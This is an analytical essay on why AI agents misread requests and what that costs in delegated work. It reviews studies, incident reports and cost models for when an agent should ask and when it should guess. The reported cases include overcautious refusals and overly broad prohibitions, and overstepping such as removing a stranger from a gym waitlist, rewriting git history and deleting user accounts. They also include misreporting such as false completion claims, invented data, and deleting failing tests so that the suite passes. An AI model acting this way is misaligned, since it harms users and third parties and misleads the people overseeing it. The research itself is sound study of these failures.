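*Beyond the Prompt* (2025) examined what developers put in the rule files of the Cursor editor. The files contained project information, coding conventions, general guidelines, instructions aimed specifically at language models, and examples. The last two were relatively uncommon. The paper suggests that many developers treat these files as an extension of ordinary documentation, which gives the model general background.

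Documentation of this kind can supply many of the missing quality standards and some design choices. It probably supplies fewer of the permissions and obvious limits, because documentation written for people rarely tells them not to delete failing tests. A rule file also has to be kept up to date. The news from Monday's meeting helps the agent only if someone adds it to the file, and someone has to remove it when the other team has finished.

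Some developers ask the assistant to write a plan or a list of requirements and use that as the reference for later work. But the assistant writes the document from the same incomplete request. *Programming by Chat* notes that the developer, who already has to check whether the code is correct, then also has to check whether the document matches her intention and whether the assistant's actions match the document.

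### Would longer requests help?

Longer requests would help with some of the failures, but Tang and colleagues attributed far more complaints to agents not following clear instructions than to underspecified instructions.

Agents also often fail when they have a full description. Lu and colleagues gave agents the task descriptions they had reconstructed, which had a median length of about 348 words. The best of twelve combinations of model and harness solved 39.3% of the tasks on a single attempt. The true rate may be higher, because when Lu and colleagues re-examined a sample of 30 tasks, they found that the tests had rejected many correct solutions. Within the same project, agents did worse on tasks with longer descriptions, but length itself may not be the cause, since larger jobs need longer descriptions.

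Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly. When a prompt stated only one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. If failures were independent, a model that met each requirement 85% of the time would meet all 19 in only about 5% of its answers. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but models also met others less often without any obvious conflict. For example, Llama's accuracy at mentioning transport options fell by 63.9%.

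The evidence on long rule files is mixed. McMillan cites an ETH Zurich study in which such files tended to reduce success on Python tasks and raised costs by over 20%. That study didn't isolate which features of the files were responsible. In his own experiment, McMillan varied the length of a rule file from 25 to 500 lines and found no detectable effect on whether Claude Code followed one simple rule in it.

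Which requirements a user writes down may matter more than how many. Yang and colleagues took requirements from developers' existing prompts and found that models met 65.2% of them when the prompt left them out. They then used a search program to choose which requirements to state to Llama 3.3, which made the prompts 41% to 45% shorter and raised accuracy by 3.8% on average. The program most often dropped formatting requirements, the kind that models most often meet without being told. On a website-building task for a coding agent, the program shortened a prompt from the Cursor community by 71.9%, and accuracy rose from 44.1% to 47.4%.

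Running such a search for a single request would be impractical, but the result suggests that the shop developer should mention the payments module and the nine failing tests rather than ask for clean code. To decide what to mention, she needs some idea of what the agent does by default, which may change with the next model update.

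## How an agent settles on the wrong goal

A request such as "show churned users" has several reasonable readings. Churned users are customers who have left, but one company might count people who cancelled a subscription and another might count people who stopped buying. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a database agent applies a simple rule, no login in 30 days, although the organisation has its own definition. The query runs and returns real customers, but the list doesn't match the organisation's definition.

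### How one reading takes over

A database query needs an exact condition, so the agent has to choose a definition of "churned" by the time it writes the query, and it may never mention that there was a choice. Most tool calls require a similar decision, since an edit has to change particular lines and a booking needs a particular class.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that early guesses are a rational response to training. Developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive answers, so a model that lacks information guesses what a typical user would probably want and answers that.

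The guess then becomes part of the history that the harness sends back to the model. If the agent saves its result as a table called "churned_users", it can query the table later without mentioning the 30 days. Wang and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which an early table leaves out the filter for deleted records. Every later analysis reuses that table, so the totals are all too high.

After a few steps, the agent has results that seem to support its reading. The query ran, and the number of users looks plausible. Wang and colleagues argue that agents on long tasks take such results as validation when they should recheck the assumption behind them. How much a result $r$ really supports reading $A$ over reading $B$ depends on how likely the result is under each:

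$$\frac{P(A \mid r)}{P(B \mid r)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(r \mid A)}{P(r \mid B)}.$$

Here $A$ might be "the user meant 30 days without a login" and $B$ "the user meant a cancelled subscription". The 30-day query returns the same rows whichever the user meant, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A successful run only shows that the agent counted inactive users correctly. A definition of churn in the company's documentation would change the odds a lot, and so would an objection from the user.

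Wang and colleagues describe this pattern without measuring how often it occurs. Some experimental evidence suggests that models have trouble moving on from an earlier version of a request. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned ordinary benchmark tasks into scripted conversations in which the user reveals some details late, changes others, and moves from one task to a related one. In their illustration, a user looking for a restaurant in New York adds that they are vegan or changes the location to Brooklyn. By the last message, the user has stated everything in the original task. GPT 5.5 solved 99.0% of a set of school maths problems when each came in a single message, but only 80.5% after six such changes.

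The model had all the information it needed by the end, so missing details can't explain the drop. But sticking to an early interpretation may explain only part of the drop, since a model could also mix up old and new details without favouring either.

### Filling a gap with something plausible

The developer who got infinite scroll instead of pagination asked the agent how to get to the next page. According to the log that Tang and colleagues published, the agent replied that the page already had "infinite scroll pagination", so there was no need to go to the next page manually. It treated the question as a request for help with the feature, but the question was a fairly strong hint that the agent had misread the original request.

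The guess was understandable, because infinite scroll and numbered pages both solve the problem of having too many items to show at once. The developer could also see immediately that there was no next-page button. The wrong definition of churn is harder to notice, because a list of inactive customers looks much like a list of customers who have left. To catch the error, the user would have to read the query or already know roughly how long the list should be.

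Some requests can't be fulfilled however the agent interprets them. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks a web agent for a product detail that the website doesn't provide. The agent makes up a plausible value instead of telling the user that the detail is missing.

### Falling back on the common version of a task

An agent can also misinterpret a request when the user has specified everything important. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that is told to "put the block in the mismatching bowl" and puts a red block in the red bowl.

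This example appears under two different types of failure. In one description, the agent fails to interpret the word "mismatching". In the other, it assumes that the goal is the usual version of the task, in which the colours match. The robot makes the same movement in both cases, so watching it wouldn't show which description is right. Saying "the bowl of a different colour" might work better if the word was the problem, but rephrasing may not help as much if the agent assumed the usual task despite the word.

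Liu and colleagues argue more generally that when a conversation leaves the user's intention uncertain, a model falls back on the intention most common in its training, which is roughly that of an average user. This would work well only for people with ordinary wishes. This explanation fits the churn example, where 30 days without a login is a common rule of thumb. It fits the bowl example less well, because the instruction was explicit.

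Coding agents also sometimes follow their habits instead of explicit instructions. Tang and colleagues attribute 4.91% of constraint violations to this. Some agents refused to use an available model because their knowledge of models was out of date. Others added checks for data that the program had already validated, although the developer had asked for minimal code. One declined to take a screenshot even though it had access to Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser.

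### Reading too loosely

Tang and colleagues found that when agents did more than the developer had asked, they had often treated a question as permission to change the code, or a small task as permission to do a larger one.

The developer who asked why slide 2 was showing in landscape ran into the first pattern. The agent reported its edit as a fix and called the new 4:3 format portrait, although a 4:3 slide is still wider than it is tall. An explanation would have answered the question as written. People do sometimes use "why" questions as requests, and someone who asks why the kitchen light is on may want it off, but the developer could have asked for a change after hearing the explanation. Instead, the agent had to undo its edit before anyone could look into slide 2.

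The small database change that became a full migration follows the second pattern. A migration is a script that records a database change so that a team can apply it the same way to every copy of the database. Many projects write a migration for every database change, so the agent may have considered it part of the job, even though the developer had asked for a minimal change.

Tang and colleagues found misread intent and overreach in the same session 1.39 times as often as chance would predict, the strongest association between any two symptoms. The definitions of the two symptoms overlap, which may explain part of this association.

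### Reading too literally

In August 2026, the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) published a notice about a case ABC News had reported the day before. An AI assistant had booked gym classes for a user further ahead than the gym permitted. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it couldn't reverse the removal.

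TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class was* adds that the user, Andrew, was running Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, a popular agent program. He wanted to move up the waitlist, and the agent moved him up by removing someone ahead of him. When he realised this, he asked the agent to put the person back, and it replied that it couldn't.

Everyone further down a waitlist moves up when someone leaves it, so the agent followed the request literally. Most people would take the request to cover only methods the gym would accept. ASD calls this kind of behaviour specification gaming, which means finding a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intention.

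Published accounts differ on what Andrew said. TechRadar reports that he asked whether the agent could get him moved up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him. If TechRadar is right, the case also resembles the one with the slides, because the agent could have answered that moving him up would require removing another customer, and let him decide.

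The accounts also don't show how the model reached its decision. It may have read the request as permission to use any method, or it may never have considered the other customer. It could even have recognised that Andrew would object and gone ahead anyway, which would not be a misreading.

TechRadar suggests that agents cheat because nobody has told them what counts as cheating. But a current model would almost certainly say no if someone asked whether it is fair to remove a stranger from a waitlist. Applying that judgment is harder when a request doesn't mention other customers. Axios describes a similar pattern across dozens of AI security breaches, in which people set the objective and agents improvised the means. Everyday requests also usually state a goal without saying how to reach it.

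An agent can also apply its own rules too literally. Wang and colleagues retell an incident from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues. An email agent refused to "share" messages containing sensitive data but agreed to "forward" the same messages. Either action would have disclosed the data, so the refusal seems to have depended on which verb the request used.

### Reading a prohibition too broadly

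The instruction "Do not touch the payments module" can also stop an agent from doing work that the user wants. The shop's coding agent might decide that the refund tests belong to the payments module and leave them broken, so the test suite would still be failing when the developer came back.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its coding agents, told not to post messages, had interpreted the instruction too broadly and applied it to automatic notices as well, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

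Agents can get an exception wrong in either direction. Besides the agent that changed file permissions everywhere despite the words "except those of mine", Wang and colleagues describe one that leaves out certain files because it assumes, without checking, that they belong to the user. Checking the ownership records would have helped that agent, but not one that had misread the exception.

They also give an example of an agent reading a prohibition too narrowly. A user asks an agent to fill in a contact form and adds, "do not invent personal info". The agent enters a made-up name and email address because it assumes placeholders are acceptable. The form submits these as the sender's details, just as it would a false identity, though a placeholder is arguably different.

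Complaints may underrepresent overly broad readings. An edit to the payments module shows up in the list of changed files, but a test the agent decided to skip doesn't. Unless the agent mentions the omission, the developer has to notice it.

### Misreadings that don't come from vague requests

Tang and colleagues trace 44.10% of misread-intent episodes to underspecified requests. About three-quarters of all the complaints they trace to such requests are cases of misread intent.

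The remaining 55.90% of misread-intent episodes have other causes, such as the agent doing too much, or none that the labelling model could identify. About 15% of all misread-intent episodes also count as overreach, including the one with the slides, which the model attributed to widened scope rather than to an unclear question. Lost context can account for at most 16%, and only if every lost-context episode was also a misreading. An agent may also act before it has looked at enough of the project.

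It can be hard to tell whether a vague request or a hasty agent caused a misreading. If the company's definition of churn is in a document the agent could have opened, one labeller might blame the user for not giving the definition, while another might blame the agent for not looking it up. For this reason, and because many of the cause labels are wrong, 44.10% is a poor estimate of how many misreadings clearer requests would prevent.

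Causes of misreading other than a vague request seem to matter more when agents work more independently, as they do in command-line sessions. Underspecified requests caused 17.65% of episodes in code editors but only 11.15% in command-line sessions, a drop of more than a third. The share of misread intent fell by only about a seventh, from 28.39% to 24.31%. The developers and their tasks also differed between the two kinds of session, which may explain some of this pattern.

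### Better models and missing information

Liu and colleagues argue that better models alone can't solve the problem. They divide a model's performance into working out what the user wants and then doing it. If $C$ is the conversation so far, $I$ a possible intention and $R$ the response, then

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I) \, P(I \mid C).$$

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of reading a request correctly and a wrong reading never leads to the right result. If the model successfully completes 80% of the tasks it understands correctly, it succeeds on 48% of all tasks. Raising the 80% to 98% brings this to about 59%, and even perfect execution can't bring it above 60%.

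The model would have to get better at inferring the user's intention, and Liu and colleagues doubt that making it larger would help. If the user left out a detail, no model can find it in the conversation, and a larger model may just get better at predicting the average user. As evidence, they reanalyse results from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* and find that stronger and weaker models lose about the same proportion of their performance when users reveal a task bit by bit.

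That evidence is shaky. Liu and colleagues put the loss at about 60% in the reanalysis but about 30% in their introduction. They also say the simulated users in those tests never corrected a model's wrong assumptions, which real users often do.

The argument also applies better to a chatbot than to an agent. The definition of churn may be missing from the conversation but present in the company's documentation or in a query a colleague wrote last month. A stronger model may be better at finding the definition, or at recognising that it needs to look for one.

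Liu and colleagues' own remedy also gives the model more information. A second model, the Mediator, rewrites the user's messages as an explicit instruction, using lessons from earlier conversations. They report that this reduced the losses for several models, including GPT-5.2. However, they drew the lessons by comparing failed benchmark conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks, and a real user's history may not contain such pairs.

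Tack and colleagues' results allow a comparison between three versions of GPT. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks the model solved from a single message, followed by the percentage it solved when the request changed along the way:

| Model | Maths | Database queries | Search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 66.0 | 49.0 → 34.0 | 72.0 → 0.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77.0 → 61.0 | 53.0 → 50.0 | 80.0 → 62.0 |
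| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80.0 → 71.0 | 65.0 → 57.0 | 86.0 → 80.0 |

From GPT 5.2 to GPT 5.5, the relative loss in coding shrank from 22.5% to 7.0%, and the loss on database queries nearly halved. The loss in search roughly doubled, and the loss in maths grew slightly. GPT 5.1's zero in coding is weak evidence of how well it understood the requests, because the model kept hitting the limit of 100 tool calls per message.

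The coding results are encouraging, but they rest on only 50 tasks. GPT 5.5 went from solving 43 tasks to solving 40. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost one task and DeepSeek V3.2 lost none, although DeepSeek was allowed twice as many tool calls. DeepSeek was also one of the weaker models on the original tasks, so general ability isn't the only thing that matters.

In maths, all nine models that Tack and colleagues tested lost between 16.2% and 23.0%. They may share a weakness that newer versions haven't fixed. Some problems may also have become ambiguous when GPT 5.1 generated the material for the conversations, in which case even a perfect model would lose points.

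These tests measure how well a model keeps up with wishes the user eventually states, but not whether it would guess an unstated definition of churn or realise that moving up a waitlist shouldn't involve removing anyone.

Real sessions include both kinds of problem. Developers complained less per message over time, but the share of those complaints that were about misread intent showed no significant trend in either editor or command-line sessions. So misreadings probably became rarer at about the same rate as complaints in general. Better models may well be part of the reason, but it's impossible to tell from the logs how much of the decline is due to them rather than to better harnesses or to developers learning to write clearer requests.

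## Why a misunderstanding costs more in delegated work than in chat

If the shop developer had asked a chatbot how to clean up her test suite, it might have given her a page of advice on consistent names and tidy imports. She would have seen within a few lines that it took "clean up" to mean "tidy", and she could have replied, "No, I mean fix the failing ones." She would have lost perhaps a minute, and nothing in her project would have changed.

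When people talk, a listener's reply shows how they understood a remark, and the speaker can correct a misunderstanding by saying "No, I meant ...". The sociologist Emanuel Schegloff described this pattern in 1992. It works well when the reply comes soon and reveals the listener's interpretation. In delegated work, where an agent takes many actions before a person looks at the result, the reply comes late and may reveal very little.

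### What delegation changes

The shop's agent may take sixty actions while the developer is in her meeting, and later actions depend on earlier ones. If it rewrites the basket code to make the tests shorter, the tests it writes afterwards will fit the new code. The developer then can't restore the old basket code without redoing those tests.

Mistakes can also pile up without anyone noticing. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 language models edit documents from 52 professional fields, including crystallography and music notation. After 20 interactions, even the strongest models, such as Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted 25% of the content on average. The errors were sparse but severe, and they look more like execution errors than misread requests. The study is therefore evidence of how damage accumulates, not of how often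 agents misunderstand instructions.

A chatbot's wrong answer changes nothing outside the chat unless the user acts on it, whereas an agent can itself change files, accounts and other people's plans. The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym waitlist couldn't put that person back, although its user objected as soon as he realised. The order of actions matters too. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a database agent deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data, so the data can't be recovered if the transfer goes wrong. They class this as a planning error, but a misread instruction could lead to the same deletion.

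Finally, a chatbot's user checks the work by reading the answer, but an agent's closing message only describes the work and may not reveal a misunderstanding. If the shop's agent deleted the nine failing tests, it could truthfully report that every test in the suite now passes. The agent that built infinite scroll called it pagination, the word the developer had used.

Other reports are false. In one case from Tang and colleagues, a developer asked an agent to verify that a task was complete and working, and the agent confirmed all ten parts. The developer's next message contained a database error about a missing column.

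### A simple cost model

A small model illustrates the effect of delegation. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent misreads the request, $c$ the cost of undoing one action, $D$ the number of actions before a person next checks the work, and $I$ the damage that nobody can undo. If the misreading affects every action until the check, the expected cost is

$$q(cD + I).$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.1, undoing an action takes one minute, and there is no lasting damage. The agent is equally likely to misread the request whether a person checks after one action or after sixty, but the expected time lost rises from 0.1 minutes to 6 minutes. With sixty actions, the developer usually loses no time, but one time in ten she comes back to an hour of repairs.

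The time it takes to undo an action isn't constant. Version control, which stores earlier states of a project, can often restore sixty edited files with one command, so $c$ may be far below a minute. The developer would still lose any good work mixed in with the bad, and restoring the files wouldn't take back an email or recover a deleted database. When later work builds on earlier work, $c$ may grow with $D$.

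Lasting damage also depends on when the check happens, because a check can prevent an irreversible action only if it comes before that action. If the agent deletes a database at its fifth action, a check after ten actions is no better at preventing the deletion than one after sixty.

Checking also takes time. Suppose a task needs $N$ actions, each check takes $k$ minutes, and the first check always reveals a misreading. Without lasting damage, the expected cost of misreading and checking together is

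$$qcD + \frac{kN}{D},$$

which is lowest when $D = \sqrt{kN/(qc)}$. For a sixty-action task with one-minute checks and the numbers above, the developer should look about every 24 actions, at a total cost of 4.9 minutes. A single check at the end would bring the total to 7 minutes, and a check after every action would bring it to about 60. So delegating can be sensible even though each misreading costs more, as long as the agent isn't about to do something irreversible.

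Among the open-source developers whose sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, most requests to coding agents involve far fewer than sixty consequential actions. The sessions contain almost 2 million tool calls for about 229,000 prompts, or roughly nine calls per prompt. Only 16.3% of the calls edited or wrote a file, though some shell commands must have changed things too. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

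A 10% chance of misreading may be too high as well. Multiplying the complaint rates that Tang and colleagues report by the share of complaints about misread intent gives about one such complaint per 27 messages in code editors and one per 81 on the command line. Developers don't report every misreading, so misreadings are probably more common than these complaints.

### How much damage the logs show

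Tang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge the damage in each of their 16,118 episodes of developer pushback. In 90.50% of them, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44% involved easily reversed damage to the code or another system, and 0.07% (11 episodes) involved damage that was hard to reverse. In nearly all the rest, the log didn't show what had happened.

These figures cover every kind of breakdown, including ordinary bugs. A quarter of the faulty-code episodes damaged the system, and these made up about half of all episodes with damage. Only about 5% of the other episodes caused damage. Misunderstandings therefore seem to cause damage less often than faulty code does, as one would expect when an agent does competent work on the wrong thing.

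In most of the 11 severe cases, by contrast, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's version history and deleted uncommitted work. The severe cases also include the agent that destroyed user accounts while changing a login system. After the developer complained about the lost data, the agent proposed changes that would have deleted the accounts again.

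The 0.07% figure is a weak estimate. GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the researchers' labels only 64% of the time. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the whole analysis on 500 sessions, the share of severe cases was below 2%, so the true share could be much higher than 0.07%. If a severe case wastes 40 hours, a share of 0.07% adds about 1.6 minutes to the average episode, while a share of 2% would add 48 minutes. The logs also exclude any damage that developers discovered after the session.

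Tang and colleagues didn't measure how much time developers lost, so the 90.50% may also include large losses. An afternoon of wrong but easily discarded work and a ten-second correction could both count as only lost effort.

Only 9.33% of the episodes had a visible resolution. The agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.49% of these, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. Tang and colleagues argue that developers keep the damage low by taking on the extra work as problems arise, and that this will be harder to sustain as agents work for longer without supervision.

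That is plausible, but the 91.49% is weak evidence for it. An episode enters the data only if the developer objected, so misreadings that the agent caught and fixed on its own are usually missing, and the figure can't show how often agents correct themselves. The data does suggest that agents notice some mistakes more easily than others. The agent corrected itself in 20.21% of cases involving malformed commands, which usually produce an error message. That percentage is presumably of resolved cases, since the whole dataset contains only about 45 self-corrections.

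### Editor and command-line sessions

Developers tend to work closely with an agent in a code editor and to hand over broader tasks on the command line. If delegation raises the cost of misunderstandings, the damage should look different in the two settings, and it does:

| | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per user message | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Share of episodes with system damage | 8.98% | 7.67% |
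| **Where the damage occurred** | | |
| Code or current task | 83.67% | 58.85% |
| Project state | 12.70% | 31.03% |
| Environment or configuration | 2.03% | 2.30% |
| External state | 1.60% | 7.82% |

Damage to project state includes committing work to the wrong branch or deploying the wrong page to a live website. External state is anything outside the project, such as the user accounts in the login case. Command-line episodes caused damage slightly less often, but more of that damage went beyond the code the agent was working on.

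Whether command-line work is riskier overall depends on whether one counts damage per session or per message. The percentages imply 134 editor episodes and 169 command-line episodes with damage to project or external state, or about 11 and 20 per 1,000 sessions. But command-line sessions contain more messages, and the published rates work out to about 1.7 such episodes per 1,000 messages in editors and 1.5 on the command line. External damage was more common on the command line by either measure, although there were only 49 such cases in total.

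Tang and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to the command line itself, because the two groups also used different agents for different tasks. A developer who wants to deploy a website may be more likely to open a command-line agent. The same patterns appeared when they compared only sessions saved with SpecStory, but the tasks still differed. An experiment would have to assign the same tasks at random to closely supervised and delegated work.

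### Interruptions and discarded code

A user who watches an agent can lower $D$ by interrupting it. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%, so they did one or the other in about half of all turns. They pushed back at a similar rate whether the agent wrote none of the committed code or nearly all of it.

The 45.7% is about nine times the rate of 0.051 episodes per message that Tang and colleagues found in command-line sessions, even though many of those sessions come from an earlier release of the same collection. Different definitions explain at least part of this gap. Baumann and colleagues count it as pushback when a user supplies a missing detail or redirects the approach. Tang and colleagues count only breakdowns with clear evidence, and they count each one once, however many messages the developer spends on it. Many of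 the corrections included in the 45.7% are probably a normal part of working out what to build.

Discarded code gives another rough measure of wasted work. Of all the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit, and users deleted 29.8%. A manual check of 100 deletions found that 92 didn't reappear in the commit in any form. Users may delete a draft because it was buggy, experimental or no longer needed, so the share of deleted lines isn't the share of requests that agents misread. The figure also leaves out work that users abandoned completely, because the dataset doesn't include those sessions.

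The share that survived was 44.3% in the first release of the data, in April 2026. Agents may have improved since then, but the two figures also describe quite different groups of users and tools, because the number of projects grew from 205 to 707 and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%.

When the agent wrote at least 99% of a commit, the median cost per 100 committed lines was \$2.71, compared with \$0.92 when the user and agent wrote it together, and the work took about twice as long. More of the agent-written code survived (65.0% versus 55.9%), but Baumann and colleagues point out that users may have kept more of it because they examined it less closely. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 3.2 times as many security flaws per line as joint ones, according to an automatic scanner, so some of the surviving code might not have passed a careful review.

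### When chat fails to repair a misreading

Chat doesn't always correct an early misreading either. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, a 2025 paper by Philippe Laban and three co-authors, tested 15 models on 600 tasks such as writing a function or a database query. The researchers split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one per message. One maths problem begins, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages reveal how fast Jay makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

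Models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When they received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the instruction accounts for little of the loss. The models often answered before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too much on those early answers.

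The researchers ran each conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less capable or less consistent. They measured aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on a task, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model could often still solve a task in its best runs, but its success in any one conversation depended much more on luck.

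The simulated user's job in this experiment was to reveal the next piece of information, not to correct the model, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of correction the shop developer would make. The results suggest that new information often fails to change the model's early guess, but a direct "No, I mean fix the failing ones" might work better.

Repeating the information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the pieces arrived one at a time, and 76.6% when a final message restated them all. It scored 90.9% when it got the pieces as a list at the start. Both the final message and the list contained the complete request, so the earlier conversation must have lowered the score.

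The models in that study are now old. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, but write that the award committee of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still considered the conclusions relevant. Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss had fallen only from 39% to 33%, although some models lost just 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

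The loss also varies with the type of task. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran 1.5 million simulated conversations in which models answered questions with the help of a document search. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. Unreliability, the variation in answer quality from run to run, rose by 47%. Some of these failures arise before the model begins its answer, because the search has returned the wrong documents.

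Training may reduce the problem. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for waiting to answer when it doesn't yet have enough information. Results on the same kind of test improved from 62.6% to 75.1%.

As a simpler remedy when a conversation goes wrong, Laban's team recommends that users ask the model to summarise all their requests so far, then start a new conversation from that summary. This leaves the wrong answers behind, provided the summary doesn't repeat the wrong reading. It is less effective in delegated work because a new session starts with the files that the last one left. If the shop's agent has already rewritten the basket code, a new agent will probably assume the developer wrote it that way. She would have to know that the first agent changed the code and restore the old version before starting again.

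## When an agent should ask instead of guessing

Before the shop developer leaves for her meeting, her agent could ask whether it should repair the nine failing tests or delete them. Answering would take her a minute or two, while a wrong guess might leave her with an hour of work to undo. But if the agent asked about every choice, she would miss the meeting, and answering could take her as long as cleaning up the tests herself.

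### The ask-or-guess rule

Suppose the agent's best guess has a chance $p$ of being wrong, and acting on a wrong guess would cost the user $L$, which includes any lasting damage. The user has a chance $u$ of giving a usable answer, and the interruption costs $k$. Asking pays on average when

$$p \times u \times L > k.$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer wants the failing tests deleted, because they check features the shop has dropped. If she does and the agent repairs them instead, she will lose 30 minutes reviewing and undoing the repairs. With a 90% chance that she knows the answer, asking saves an average of $0.2 \times 0.9 \times 30 = 5.4$ minutes. Asking takes only two minutes, so the agent should ask.

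The agent also has to pick a naming style for the tests, and there is a 50% chance that the user will dislike its choice. Having the agent rename the tests would take her 30 seconds, so asking first would save her at most 15 seconds on average, before counting the time the question takes. A question that takes two minutes wouldn't be worth asking even if the agent were certain to pick the wrong style.

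The answer also has to change what the agent does. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the payments rule covers a shared folder outside the payments module. As long as its work doesn't involve that folder, it would act the same way whatever the answer, so it has no reason to ask. The question becomes worth asking once a refund test fails because of a function in that folder.

The harm from interrupting also depends on the situation. If the developer is already in her meeting and the agent can't continue without an answer, a one-minute question may delay the work by an hour.

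Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, score an agent's options in a similar way:

$$Q = P(\text{success}) - \lambda \times \text{interaction cost} - \eta \times P(\text{critical error}).$$

A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required authorisation. The weights of the two penalties are $\lambda$ and $\eta$. The agent can ask the user, search for information, or make a reversible or irreversible change. The researchers saved 1,036 decision points from simulated tasks and copied each one several times. In each copy, they forced the agent to take a different option for one turn, then let it finish the task as usual.

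Always asking scored 0.165 lower than always taking whichever single option worked best, on a scale where certain success is worth 1. Always making an irreversible change scored 0.210 lower, and always searching only 0.007 lower. The low score for asking partly reflects the penalty the researchers set for each question. The measurements are also noisy. When the researchers repeated the labelling, the best option changed at 345 of 725 decision points, so even a record of what happened under every option often doesn't settle whether the agent should have asked.

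### Noticing that something is missing

An agent must notice that a request leaves something open before it can decide whether to ask about it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each, leaving out details such as error messages and code. Agents received either the full or the short version and could ask questions if anything was unclear. Ideally, an agent would ask about all the short versions and none of the full ones.

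Claude Sonnet 4 was right about whether to ask in 74% of cases. It failed to ask on 44% of the short versions and asked needlessly on 8% of the full ones. Telling it in the prompt that asking was critical to success raised its accuracy to 89%. Other models responded differently to the same prompts. Qwen 3 Coder, which writes code about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, never asked under any prompt. With more encouragement to ask, Llama 3.1 70B did so on more than 90% of the issues, whether full or short, while DeepSeek-v2 asked less.

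This measures whether an agent asks about missing information, not whether it notices the gap, since it might notice and decide to guess. The models are also old. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested three newer models on office tasks with missing information, running 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh given that every session had missing information, though some of the gaps were harmless.

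Training can improve an agent's decision about whether to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions, and across vague and complete instructions together, it judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of cases. Some other methods asked at a similar rate but judged much less accurately, so a high rate of asking isn't good evidence of good judgment.

In ordinary use, Claude Code stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

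### Choosing the question

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, compared models that write questions for a coding agent. The agent worked on 250 shortened issues, and a simulated user answered the questions from the full version before it began:

| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
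| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Agent sees the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI is a small model trained to ask for useful information that a user could plausibly provide. It solved only three more issues than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. CLARITI asked about 21 questions for each additional issue solved, and GPT-5 about 39. If each question takes a minute to answer, CLARITI's questions are worthwhile when a failed fix would take up more than about 21 minutes of the user's time. That threshold would probably be different for a stronger coding agent than the open model in this experiment.

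Users were most likely to answer questions about something they could see or copy, such as "Which Python version?" or a request for an error log. "What is the optimal version?" requires the user to solve part of the problem. CLARITI used 26.4% of its questions to find out exactly what had gone wrong, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. Of the different kinds of information, this was the most strongly associated with success, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

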